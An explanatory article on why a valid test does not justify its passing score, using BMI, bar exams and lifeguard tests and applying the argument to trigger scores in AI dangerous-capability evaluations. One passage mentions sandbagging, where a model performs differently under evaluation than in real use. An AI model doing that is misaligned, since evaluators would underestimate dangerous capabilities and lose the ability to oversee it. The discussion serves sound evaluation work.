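# Confusing a valid test with a valid passing score

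## What a passing score claims and what test validation shows

A passing score, or cut score, is the point on a test's scale at which people begin to treat scores differently. For example, a law graduate who reaches it gets a licence, and one who falls just below it does not. Using a passing score assumes both that the test measures the right ability well and that this particular score marks enough of that ability for the decision at hand. These claims need different evidence, and it is an error to treat evidence about the measurement as evidence about the passing score. The error can arise wherever a score decides something, including in schools, licensing, hiring and medicine. More recently, it can also arise in testing artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, where a score can lead a developer to add safeguards before releasing a model.

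A 1998 change in American health guidelines shows that a cut score can change while the measure stays the same. The body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. American health surveys had counted men as overweight from a BMI of 27.8 and women from 27.3. In June 1998 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, or NHLBI (1998), announced guidelines under which overweight begins at 25 for both sexes. California Healthline's *OBESITY*, a digest of that month's press coverage, reported that the change would move 29 million Americans from normal weight to overweight, without any change in what they weighed. For an adult 5 feet 6 inches tall, the line dropped from about 170 pounds to about 155, according to the measurement researcher Michael Kane. He used the episode in The Bar Examiner (2002), a magazine about admission to the legal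 profession, to show how much a cut score can matter.

The two lines were set for different reasons. NHLBI's *Prevalence and Time Trends* describes the old one as the 85th percentile of BMI among people in their twenties in a survey of 1976 to 1980, a statistical marker with "no particular relation" to any specific rise in disease risk. The 24-member panel behind the new guidelines relied instead on research that related BMI to illness and death. Its chairman, Xavier Pi-Sunyer, said there was solid evidence that the risk of cardiovascular and other diseases rises significantly above 25. This evidence is a better basis for a line, but it does not single out 25. The same guideline text describes the levels as "somewhat arbitrary" because risk rises continuously with weight.

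None of this changed the evidence that BMI measures what its users want it to measure. BMI correlates strongly with total body fat, and the correlation is the same whether overweight begins at 25 or at 28, so it is not evidence for either line. People also made the reverse mistake. *Flawed formula* (Toledo Blade, 2014) recalls that the new line prompted many to question the real meaning of BMI. Some of the doubts were fair, since very muscular people can have a high BMI without the health risks, but that is a flaw in the measurement and exists wherever the line is drawn.

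### Kane's two assumptions

Testing specialists call the ability or quality that a test is meant to measure its construct, such as body fat for BMI or readiness to practise law for a bar examination. Validity evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of the scores. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, ties validity to a specific interpretation of scores for a given use. "A valid test" is therefore shorthand, and it usually means that good evidence connects the scores to the construct.

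A performance standard is a verbal description of how much of the ability is enough, or too much, for a given decision. The cut score is the number used to apply that description. In *Setting Performance Standards*, a training module for people who run tests, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) quote Kane's distinction between the standard, as the conceptual version of the desired competence, and the passing score, as the operational version. They add that people often use "performance standard" as a synonym for the cut score. NCME's entry for the term covers both the verbal descriptions and the score ranges. This loose usage probably contributes to the error, because calling a cut score a "performance standard" can make it seem already justified.

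The standard account of what a cut score needs is from Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*. He argued that reading a passing score in terms of a performance standard depends on two assumptions:

- **Correspondence.** The passing score matches the performance standard, in the sense that people who score above it are likely to meet the standard and people who score below it are not.
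- **Reasonableness.** The performance standard is itself reasonable, given the purpose of the decision.

The description of competence and the passing score can be wrong independently. A panel might describe the right level of competence but set a score that lets through many people who lack it. Or it might set a score that matches its description exactly, but describe far more competence than the job requires.

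The 1998 dispute divides along the same lines. Judy Stern, the only panel member to vote against the guidelines, said her colleagues had misquoted the data, which challenges the link between the number and the risk. C. Everett Koop, a former US Surgeon General, complained that the new definition complicated health officials' existing struggle to bring very heavy people down to safer weights. Other critics feared that doctors would turn to diet drugs sooner. These last two objections are about whether the standard suits its purpose, and a person could hold them while accepting every figure on disease risk.

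In The Bar Examiner, Kane gives the example of a test for lifeguards. Nearly everyone would accept that a lifeguard must be able to swim out some distance and bring back an unconscious person, and would accept a test in which candidates do just that. People can still disagree about how far and how fast candidates should have to swim, and how heavy the person they bring back should be.

Watching more candidates swim might show that the test gives consistent results, or that its best performers also do best in real rescues, but it would not show what the passing score should be. The required distance depends on the water. At a small pool the farthest bather may be fifteen metres from the edge, while off an open beach the distance could be ten times that, so the same test would need two different passing scores. The time limit depends on how long a person can survive without air. The load depends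 on who swims there and on how many rescues of unusually heavy people the employer is prepared to see fail, which is a policy decision.

Kane did not conclude that any line is as good as another. The purpose of having lifeguards rules out a ten-metre swim at the beach, and in his view there are some cases, this one among them, where goal and context narrow the reasonable choices a good deal without fixing a single point. He also thought a vague performance standard a more serious fault than an imprecise cut score. With a clear standard one can live with some uncertainty about the number. Without one there is no basis for the number at all, even roughly. Kane and Kane (2018) put the general point this way: people set passing scores and do not find them, so one should ask whether a score achieves its purpose at an acceptable cost. (Whether this makes every cut score arbitrary is an old dispute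 among testing specialists.)

### The missing premises

The error is to infer that because a test measures X well, people above the passing score have enough X. The full argument needs three premises.

1. The test measures X well.
2. For this decision, enough X means level L, and L is a reasonable thing to require.
3. People who score at or above the line probably have L, and people who score below it probably do not.

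People who pass probably have enough X for the decision if the test measures X well, there is a good case for the performance standard that defines "enough", and the cut score corresponds to that standard. The faulty argument reaches the same conclusion from the first premise alone. That premise is necessary, because no score on a test that measured X badly could correspond to any level of X. Good validity evidence therefore removes one large objection to the cut score, which may lead people to feel that it has removed the others.

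A passing score needs its own evidence even if validity is defined to include it. On that definition, validity belongs to a use of the test, so a test used for pass-or-fail decisions is not fully validated until its passing score has support. Calling the test valid and its passing score unsupported would then be a contradiction. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, quoted by Cizek and colleagues, gives this reading some backing, since it treats checking the appropriateness of the cut score as a critical element of validity. Under this reading, a person who defends a passing score by citing a high correlation has not finished validating the test, and the missing evidence is the same.

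The code also has separate requirements for cut scores, and a tester could meet all its requirements for content and reliability without meeting any of these. Testers should document the rationale for a cut score and the procedure that produced it. Where feasible, they should base cut scores that separate meaningfully different categories on sound data about how test performance relates to relevant criteria. They should report the measurement error near each cut score, because a test that is accurate on average can be imprecise there. For licensing examinations, the required level of performance should depend on what acceptable practice demands, and nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass.

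### From a threat to a trigger score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help towards severe harm. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests under published safety policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which describe in words a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

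OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, illustrates the whole chain. It starts with a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One threat model covers terror attacks by non-state groups using known biological or chemical agents. OpenAI derives from it a threshold called "High", which a model reaches if it can give novices, people with only a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. The usual word for this kind of gain, how much better people do with a model than without it, is uplift. OpenAI then runs evaluations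 that indicate when a model may have reached the threshold. If it has, the company must put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company, and tighten its security.

Before an evaluation can lead to safeguards, there has to be a trigger score, the result that a developer treats as a sign that the model has reached the threshold or come near it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly sets each threshold at a level of ability where misuse becomes possible, and then ties it to "some concrete, measurable score" on the evaluations. The evaluation, trigger score, threshold and safeguards each have a counterpart in a licensing examination.

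| Step | Bar examination | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Incompetent lawyers harm their clients | Threat model: for example, a novice creates a known biological threat with a model's help |
| Level of ability, in words | Performance standard: the basic competence expected of a new lawyer | Capability threshold: meaningful help to novices |
| Test | Examination papers | Sets of tasks for the model |
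| Point on the scale | Cut score | Trigger score |
| Result of reaching it | Licence to practise | Stronger safeguards |

Kane's assumptions apply to trigger scores with little change. The correspondence assumption is that models above the trigger score can probably do what the threshold describes and that models below it probably cannot. The reasonableness assumption is that the threshold sits where stronger safeguards are needed. Showing that a set of biology questions is accurate, difficult and relevant does not by itself support either assumption. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes a related argument about AI benchmarks in general. Even if the claim that a model has some capability is well supported, using the test result in practice needs a separate justification.

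Developers differ in how fully they specify in advance which scores would meet a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes thresholds in words and matches them to safeguards, but the company says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed them. That is a performance standard without a fixed cut score. It avoids false precision, but someone must still decide whether the results meet the threshold, so the question of correspondence becomes whether that person's judgment is sound. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, by contrast gives full credit only if a developer states which score ranges would indicate that a capability is present or absent, briefly justifies them, and discloses whether it chose them before or after running the test.

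These lines have already had consequences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

The comparison with human testing breaks down in one important place. A high score on a bar examination grants permission, while a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation brings restrictions. Developers therefore draw their most important conclusion from low scores. Shah and colleagues say that they would typically use the evaluations to argue that a model lacks the ability for misuse, so that no mitigations are necessary. In this setting the error takes the form: *this test measures the dangerous ability well, therefore a model below this score does not have too much of it.*

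The reversal also changes which mistakes hurt the public. In licensing, Kane and Kane warn that a passing score set too low exposes clients to malpractice, and one set too high keeps out competent lawyers and makes legal help scarcer. In an AI evaluation, the public is at risk from a miss, when a dangerous model scores below the trigger. A false alarm, when a harmless model reaches the trigger, costs the developer money and reduces users' access. Caution therefore means raising the passing score in licensing but lowering the trigger in an AI evaluation.

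A law graduate has every reason to do their best, but a model may score low because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools. Seven of the twelve policies METR compared include an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate the model. OpenAI also lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under evaluation than it would in real conditions, as a research concern. One of its proposed responses is to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. That amounts to lowering the trigger score to allow for ability the test failed to bring out, and the size of that allowance also needs to be justified.

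## The formal argument: one valid test allows many passing scores

Good evidence about a test does not determine its passing score, because the same evidence can lead to different passing scores. In an invented example, the test and all the evidence for it stay fixed, but the best passing score changes by more than twenty points.

### Three triggers on one test

Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation is scored from 0 to 100. Experts have already sorted many AI models into harmless and dangerous, using slower and more expensive methods, and the developer now runs all of them through the new evaluation. Harmless models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of each group scores within 10 points of its average.

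The groups overlap, so every trigger score produces some errors. A trigger of 60 is the dangerous group's average, so half of that group scores below it. It is also two standard deviations above the harmless group's average, and only about 2% of a normal distribution lies that far above its average. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Trigger score | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
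|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a common summary of how well a test separates two groups. It plots the share of dangerous models caught against the share of harmless models flagged as the trigger moves down from above every score. The three rows of the table are three points on one such curve. A useless test gives a diagonal line, because lowering the trigger flags equal shares of both groups. A perfect test catches every dangerous model before it flags any harmless one.

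The area under the curve is 0.5 for the useless test and 1 for the perfect one. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the gap between two such scores averages 20 points, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the dangerous model scores higher 92% of the time. The area is therefore 0.92, and most people would call the test good.

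That figure is the same whether the trigger is 40, 50 or 60, because changing the trigger only selects a different point on the same curve, and the area is calculated from the whole curve. Much other validity evidence doesn't depend on the trigger either. Experts can review the questions, and statisticians can check that repeated runs agree, before anyone has proposed a trigger.

A developer could also report the results at one trigger, such as "a trigger of 50 catches 84% and flags 16%." This is evidence about the trigger and is more useful than the area alone. But somebody still has to decide whether missing 16% of dangerous models is acceptable.

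### The least-cost trigger

One way to choose among the points on the curve is to put a cost on each kind of mistake and look for the trigger with the lowest total. This takes three more quantities. Let p be the share of dangerous models among those the developer will test, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. For a trigger at c, the average cost per model is:

p × M × (share of dangerous models below c) + (1 − p) × F × (share of harmless models at or above c)

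Now raise the trigger by a sliver. The few models whose scores lie in that sliver go from flagged to unflagged. Each dangerous one among them becomes a miss and adds M to the cost. Each harmless one stops being a false alarm and saves F. While the savings exceed the added cost, it pays to keep raising the trigger. The best trigger is the point where the two balance:

p × M × (height of the dangerous curve at c) = (1 − p) × F × (height of the harmless curve at c)

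For two normal curves with averages of 60 and 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the height of the dangerous curve divided by the height of the harmless one works out at e^((c − 50)/5). The curves are equally high at 50. At 55 the dangerous curve is about 2.7 times as high. Putting this ratio into the balance and taking natural logarithms gives the least-cost trigger:

c = 50 + 5 ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

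The validation study supplies the 50, which is the midpoint between the two averages, and the 5, which is the variance (100) divided by the gap between them (20). The study does not supply anything inside the brackets.

| Share of dangerous models | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Least-cost trigger | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Equal | 50 | 84% | 16% |
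| Half | 10 times as high | 38.5 | 98% | 56% |
| One in ten | Equal | 61 | 46% | 2% |
| One in ten | 10 times as high | 49.5 | 85% | 17% |

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 models and only 100 of them are dangerous. A trigger of 50 produces about 16 misses and 143 false alarms, or 159 mistakes. A trigger of 61 produces about 54 misses and 16 false alarms, or 70 mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad, 61 is the better trigger, even though it misses more than half of the dangerous models. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, 50 is much better, because its mistakes are as bad as about 300 false alarms, compared with about 555 for the trigger of 61.

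None of the three inputs comes from validating the test. The loss from a miss depends on the threat model and on how much harm the safeguards would prevent. The loss from a false alarm depends on what users and the developer lose when a harmless model gets safeguards. The share of dangerous models depends on which models the developer will test in future, and the share in the validation sample is a guide to that only if the developer drew the sample to match. If the share of dangerous models rises from a tenth to half as models improve, the trigger with the lowest expected loss, when the two losses are equal, falls from 61 to 50, even though the test is unchanged.

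Testing specialists use a simpler version of this calculation. *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (Shepard, 1980) describes the contrasting-groups method, in which judges identify people who have clearly mastered a subject and people who clearly have not, and then compare the two groups' scores. Setting the cut score where the two groups' score curves cross gives the fewest mistakes overall. Zieky and Livingston, who invented the method, let users move the cut up or down to reduce whichever mistake they consider more serious.

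The method also depends on an earlier judgment about which models are harmless and which are dangerous. Suppose a more cautious panel moves the borderline models from the harmless group to the dangerous one. Both averages fall, say to 35 and 55, because these models scored among the highest in the first group and score among the lowest in the second. If the spread stays at 10, the area under the curve is still 0.92, but the trigger for even odds and equal costs falls to 45.

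Shepard reports a real case of this kind from Koffler's study of New Jersey's mathematics competency test. In the 11th grade, the scores of students teachers had judged competent overlapped so much with the scores of those judged incompetent that the statistically chosen cut score passed every student. One possible explanation was that the weakest students had already dropped out, so the students teachers called incompetent would have looked only marginal in a younger class.

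### What a correlation leaves out

Many validation studies report a correlation instead of comparing two groups. A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one falls as the other rises). Suppose the developer also runs trials in which novices attempt a safe stand-in task with each model's help, and records the share who succeed. With equal numbers of harmless and dangerous models, the test scores average 50 with a standard deviation of about 14. Suppose the success rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their correlation with the test scores is 0.7.

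In units of standard deviations, the correlation is the slope of the best straight line from score to outcome. A model one standard deviation above average on the test should be 0.7 standard deviations above average in the trials. Converted to ordinary units, the prediction is:

predicted success rate = 30 + 0.7 × (10/14) × (score − 50) = 30 + 0.5 × (score − 50)

So each extra point on the test goes with half a percentage point more success. To get a trigger from this line, someone has to decide what success rate is too high. With the same correlation of 0.7, the trigger is 40 if that rate is 25%, 50 if it is 30%, and 60 if it is 35%.

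Even after people have agreed on a limit, a correlation alone is not enough to set the trigger. If every success rate in the trials had been 20 points higher, the correlation would still be 0.7, but the trigger for a 30% limit would be 10 instead of 50. Setting the trigger also requires the average success rate, which the correlation does not include.

The correlation does show how far individual models scatter around the line, here with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the scatter is normally distributed, a model that scores exactly 50 has an even chance of a success rate above 30%. A cautious developer who wants that chance to be at most one in ten for any model below the trigger would have to lower the trigger to about 32. The size of the scatter comes from the study, but the developer has to choose the one-in-ten limit.

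### When measurement evidence does narrow the choice

Evidence about measurement can still bear on a passing score. For example, if the standard deviation in each group were 5 instead of 10, the area under the curve would be 0.998, and the number in front of the logarithm in the formula would shrink from 5 to 1.25. The least-cost triggers in the table would then run from about 47 to 53 instead of from 38.5 to 61. Two people who disagreed tenfold about the cost of a miss would choose triggers less than three points apart.

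This only helps if there is a gap between the groups. If ability is continuous, some models will always be close to the cut score, and a more precise test just places them on the scale more exactly. Shepard pointed out that a good test can distinguish people well above a cut score from people well below it, but that people slightly above and slightly below are almost indistinguishable, however carefully the panel chose the cut.

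**The test samples the requirement itself.** If a job regularly involves lifting objects of up to 50 pounds, the passing score on a lifting test is 50 pounds. Kane, in The Bar Examiner, also cites research that estimated the minimum aerobic capacity needed to fight fires at 33.5 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. Setting the passing score still takes some judgment, because aerobic capacity declines with age and a fire service may want recruits well above the minimum.

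Older height and weight rules for police officers and firefighters had no such basis, and American courts threw out many of them because employers could not show how they related to the work. One height rule that survived was for airline pilots, who must be able to see out of the cockpit and reach all the controls. Height is as easy to measure in a police recruit as in a pilot, but police work, unlike the design of a cockpit, did not determine what the height limit should be.

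For the worst harms, nobody can responsibly test a model on the real task, so evaluations use parts of it or safe substitutes. The closer a substitute is to the whole task, the more informative a success or failure is by itself, but someone must still decide how many successes in ten attempts is too many.

**A study finds the score that matches a level people have already agreed on.** If everyone accepts a 30% success rate as the limit, the regression line above does give a trigger, plus or minus its uncertainty. Shepard says such methods assume that a standard already exists for the outcome, and translate it into a test score. In medicine, for example, the outcome might be a doctor's performance in clinical practice. The translation can be very useful, but someone must first decide how good clinical practice has to be. General school competence is supposed to prepare students for adult life,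 and there is no agreed measure of success in adult life to translate into a test score.

**The outcome changes abruptly at some score.** Suppose novices' success stayed near 5% with every model scoring up to 55 and was about 50% with every model above 58. Then almost any limit people chose for novices' success would put the trigger between 55 and 58. The American education researcher James Block looked for something similar in 1972. He taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders, most of them in groups that had to reach 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% on a mastery test before they finished. The 95% group had the highest achievement afterwards, but the 85% group had the best attitudes to algebra.

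Neither curve had a sharp corner. To choose a passing score, Block would have had to decide how much a good attitude is worth compared with more algebra. Shepard thought that a sudden step in such curves was plausible but rare.

**The test is too imprecise at some scores to set the trigger there.** Suppose most of the questions in the example are moderately difficult, so that scores near 50 have a typical error of 3 points and scores near 30 an error of 8. A model whose true level is 5 points above the trigger would then score below it about one time in twenty if the trigger is 50, and more than one time in four if it is 30. A developer who wants a low trigger because they believe a miss is far worse than a false alarm would have good reason to add easier questions first. This kind of evidence can rule out some triggers, but it can't determine which of the rest to use. *An NCME Instructional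 Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) notes that the 1985 edition of the profession's testing standards already asked testers to report the error near the cut score, but ranked this below its other guidelines on passing scores.

### Glass and the charge of arbitrariness

Cizek's module also includes some history that helps explain the error. Much early work on passing scores rested on the assumption, often unstated, that each test has a correct passing score that can be estimated, as a pollster estimates the average income of a town. If that were true, better measurement would bring testers closer to the correct score. By the late 1970s, many specialists had stopped believing it.

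In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), a monograph that became a well-known journal article in 1978, Gene Glass argued that every attempt to derive a passing score is either openly arbitrary or rests on arbitrary premises. He accepted that licensing tests usually correlate with things that matter, and noted that American law required hiring tests to do so. He still thought such tests gave no sensible way to divide competent people from incompetent ones. His example was the written driving test, which typically requires about 90% to pass. He wrote that the choice between 2, 5 or 10 permitted errors was completely arbitrary, and he saw little reason to think the roads would be less safe if the number were doubled or tripled.

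He reviewed six kinds of method for setting a cut score. One weighs mistakes by how serious they are. He objected that somebody has to choose the weights, and different people will choose different ones. The brackets in the formula above illustrate the same point.

Glass had stronger evidence against methods in which experts study the questions and say how a barely competent person would do. Andrew and Hecht had asked eight judges to set a standard for a 180-question national certifying examination by each of two established methods. Under Ebel's method, which sorts the questions by difficulty and relevance, the judges expected a barely competent candidate to answer 69% correctly. Under Nedelsky's, in which judges decide which wrong answers such a candidate could rule out, they expected 46%. Glass estimated that about 7% of candidates would pass at the higher standard and 63% at the lower.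 His rough assumptions about the scores affect those pass rates but not the gap between the standards. Later comparisons also found large differences. In one, 23% of general surgery candidates failed under Nedelsky's method and 46% under a variant of Ebel's.

Glass thought the idea of minimal competence was the same kind of mistake as the "minimal lethal dose" in toxicology. That term meant a dose just large enough to kill most animals of a species, and toxicologists gave it up because no such sharp point exists. Whatever typing speed someone might call the minimum for a secretary, some employed secretaries type more slowly.

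Glass therefore proposed that educators should judge change instead, since most people can agree that a rise in reading scores is good and a fall is bad. In 1975 a large Florida school district replaced its definition of "mentally retarded", an IQ below 75, with one that combined several cut-offs. Large numbers of pupils suddenly moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training for them, and after a chaotic first month the district went back to the old rule. Glass would have moved the line slightly, to reduce the share of pupils in special classes from about 10% to 8% or 7%, and then watched what happened. He admitted that his proposal has a similar problem, because someone must still decide how large a fall in scores is too large.

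The main reply, from James Popham and Ronald Hambleton, was that "arbitrary" has two meanings. A passing score is arbitrary in the sense that it depends on judgment, but the people who set it need not be thoughtless or capricious. Shepard agreed but did not think this refuted Glass, because careful judges still divide a continuum at a point where the people on either side hardly differ.

Hambleton also defended the conflicting methods, arguing that they define competence differently and so should give different passing scores. Shepard seems right to reply that a school board sees only the word "competent", whichever method produced the score, and has no way of knowing which definition was used.

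Several of Glass's critics added that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepted this if somebody will make pass-or-fail decisions with or without the test, and if the standard's benefits outweigh the harm from its mistakes. The test also has to provide useful information for the decision. The condition about decisions clearly holds for AI models. A developer either adds the safeguards before release or does not, so refusing to name a trigger for them would leave the standard unstated, not remove it. Glass preferred evidence of change, which can show that a new model is more capable than the last one, but not whether the increase calls for stronger safeguards.

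The worked example shows how much careful judgment can narrow the choice of trigger. Shepard suggested that people who cannot say exactly how much worse one mistake is than another should try a few plausible ratios and see how the results change. With equal numbers of harmless and dangerous models, the best trigger is 46.5 if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and 44.5 if it is three times as bad. A panel that could agree only on "two or three times" would still narrow the trigger to a two-point range, and a critic who wanted it at 60 would have to explain why a miss is less serious than a false alarm.

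But if the panel's estimates of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm ran from equally bad to a thousand times worse, the trigger could be anywhere from 50 down to about 15.5. Panelists could easily disagree that much when a miss could cause thousands of deaths and a false alarm delays a release. So even careful judgment can leave a very wide range, and Glass's complaint is stronger for catastrophic harms than for a driving test.

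Kane replied that Glass had generalised too far, since some standards are as closely tied to real-world requirements as the lifeguard's. A building in an earthquake zone should withstand the stresses typical of earthquakes there, and although people may argue about the safety margin, nobody would call the requirement arbitrary. School-leaving tests are at the other extreme. Future engineers need a lot of mathematics while many other people get by with arithmetic, so nothing outside the school determines how much a graduate should know.

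In Kane's view, a performance standard is easiest to defend when it comes from a well-defined requirement and when falling short poses a specific risk. Capability thresholds for AI models are each tied to a particular harm, but the requirement is less well defined, because nobody has yet measured precisely how much help turns a novice into a serious threat. In how easy they are to defend, these thresholds therefore fall between the standards for lifeguards and those for school-leavers.

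A more recent argument denies that a passing score can misclassify anyone. In James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, a short exchange from 2011, Gregory Stone argued that if a panel defines the standard as mastery of particular content, anyone who passes has mastered that content, so the result can't be wrong. This works as long as the claim is only about the content. Stone warned that mastering a test's content is not the same as competence, which involves much more than one score. By the same reasoning, even if a model can indisputably answer a test's questions, the claim that it could help someone cause mass harm may still be false.

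None of these positions supports inferring a good passing score from a good test. If Glass is right, nothing can fully support a passing score, not even evidence about measurement. If his critics are right, good reasons can support one, but the reasons they had in mind were requirements, costs and considered judgments about competence. Shepard said that the case for an imperfect standard depends first on the validity of the test, and then on costs and benefits.

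### If only interpretations can be valid

Another objection is to the phrase "a valid test" itself. The view that only interpretations of scores can be valid, never tests, comes mainly from the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Samuel Messick. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls validity an overall evaluative judgment and treats what earlier writers had often called different kinds of validity as aspects of a single concept. Specialists often call this the unitary view. He lists six aspects, including the test's content, its relation to outside measures and the consequences of using it. On this view, the phrase "a valid test with an unsupported passing score" is imprecise.

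The criticism of the wording is fair, but the error is easy to restate in the stricter vocabulary. Take two interpretations of the scores in the worked example:

- A model with a higher score is more likely to be dangerous.
- A model that scores below 50 does not need stronger safeguards.

The area of 0.92 strongly supports the claim about higher scores. The claim about models below 50 also depends on the share of dangerous models, the consequences of mistakes and how the experts sorted the models. The error is to treat support for the first claim as support for the second. The unitary view makes this error easier to see because anyone who follows it has to say which interpretation of the scores the evidence supports.

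If validity is one overall judgment, though, plenty of good evidence about measurement may seem to make up for a lack of evidence about the decision. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the two should never have been combined in one judgment. He separates the question of what the scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. For a high school biology test, the questions would be whether the scores reflect mastery of the biology curriculum, and whether a school should use them to award diplomas.

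Cizek holds that evidence about what a test measures cannot make up for missing evidence about whether its scores should be used for a given purpose, or the reverse. The test must agree closely with the curriculum if schools are to use the scores for diplomas, but that agreement does not otherwise strengthen the case for using them. If the diploma requirement persuaded more students to stay in school, that would not show that the test measures biology. In a medical example he borrows from the researcher William Mehrens, whether a raised PSA reading accurately indicates prostate cancer is a separate issue from the consequences of any treatment that follows. Cizek's list of evidence about use covers consequences, costs, alternatives to testing and fairness, and he puts the rates of false positives and false negatives under consequences.

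Most of this agrees with the formal argument, and the claim that evidence on one question cannot compensate for gaps in the other comes close to stating the error in general terms. But the profession has not adopted Cizek's terminology. The 2014 edition of its testing standards still defines validity in terms of interpretations "for proposed uses of tests". Some years earlier, Kane had pointed out that the field could move questions of use under another heading, but would then have to rewrite much of its standard advice. Cizek replied that it should. In practice the work is already partly divided. The fifth edition of NCME's *Educational Measurement*, the field's handbook, published in December 2025, has separate chapters on validity and standard setting by different authors.

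Whether a test is valid and whether its passing score is valid are not completely separate questions. Cizek himself describes an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close to the workers that the men, whose arms were longer on average, had no room to move quickly, and more of them failed. Their higher failure rate revealed a fault in what the test measured. Similarly, if a trigger kept flagging models that later proved harmless, we might have reason to doubt its questions as well as its threshold.

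Kane's two assumptions about a passing score fall on different sides of Cizek's division. Whether the required level is reasonable is a question about use, but whether people who pass have reached that level is a question about what a score means. Someone who accepted the division might therefore validate the scale, treat everything about the cut score as a question of use, and assume that the meaning of a pass was already settled.

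In the worked example, a model that scores below the trigger of 50 has a 16% chance of being dangerous if half of all models are dangerous, and a 2% chance if a tenth are. The test, the trigger and the validation study are the same in both cases.

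## Schools, licensing and hiring: sound tests with disputed passing scores

Like the hypothetical developer choosing between triggers of 50 and 61, schools, licensing boards and employers choose cutoffs, but theirs apply to real people. Reviewers have sometimes examined a test and its passing score separately. Many reviewers start from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and NCME publish together.

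### The professional rules

Under the Standards, the use of a test cannot be justified without validity evidence, but that evidence is not enough by itself. According to the chapter *Validity*, people deciding whether to use a test generally also weigh its costs, its benefits and any harm it may do.

*Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), a chapter of the field's handbook, reports that setting a passing score involves both value judgments and empirical evidence under the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. A panel's opinion of how much a nurse should know is therefore not enough on its own, and neither is a statistical analysis of nurses' scores.

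Under the 1999 edition, testers who sort people into categories should estimate what percentage would land in the same category if they took the test twice. Cizek and colleagues quote this rule in their training module. The estimate is a good check on measurement near the passing score, but it can't show that the passing score is in the right place. If the score were so low that everyone passed both times, the estimate would be 100%.

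The Standards set no minimum figures for evidence such as agreement among panelists. This is because acceptable values depend on the context and measurement experts do not agree on what they should be, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). A testing body can therefore collect every kind of evidence on the list, get poor results and still have followed the Standards.

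A joint committee is now revising the 2014 edition. NCME's conference programme, *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), lists a 10 April session on the revision's foundations. A companion session organised with AERA covered proposed major changes to the chapters on developing, administering and scoring tests, and the committee was still inviting comments.

Most licensing bodies set passing scores with some version of the Angoff method. For each question, panelists estimate what proportion of barely qualified candidates would answer correctly. If a panelist estimates 60%, the question adds 0.6 to that panelist's total, and the average of the panelists' totals becomes the panel's passing score.

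Margolis and colleagues describe several problems with how panels set passing scores, none of which better questions would solve. Panelists who qualified long ago may forget how little a beginner knows and expect too much. Others may underestimate how hard candidates study for the examination. Experienced practitioners may also like a high passing score because it keeps competitors out, while teachers may prefer a low one because their courses look better when students pass.

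Some boards therefore also use the Hofstee method, in which panelists state the highest and lowest failure rates they would accept and compare these with the results of their question-by-question estimates. Margolis and colleagues recommend that boards with enough money repeat the process with a different panel, to see how much the passing score depends on who the panelists are.

### The Nation's Report Card

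The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), often called the Nation's Report Card, has measured what American pupils know since 1969. Since the early 1990s, it has also reported results using three achievement levels: Basic, Proficient and Advanced. The National Assessment Governing Board, which is responsible for the levels, considers NAEP the country's foremost resource for measuring pupils' progress. The levels have been more disputed than the scores.

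Under federal law, the NAEP achievement levels remain on a trial basis until the commissioner for education statistics determines, after an evaluation, that they are "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". The commissioner had not done so by December 2016, when the National Assessment Governing Board wrote the reply published in its *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). By then the levels had been in use for about 25 years and had been evaluated in 1993, 1998 and 2009.

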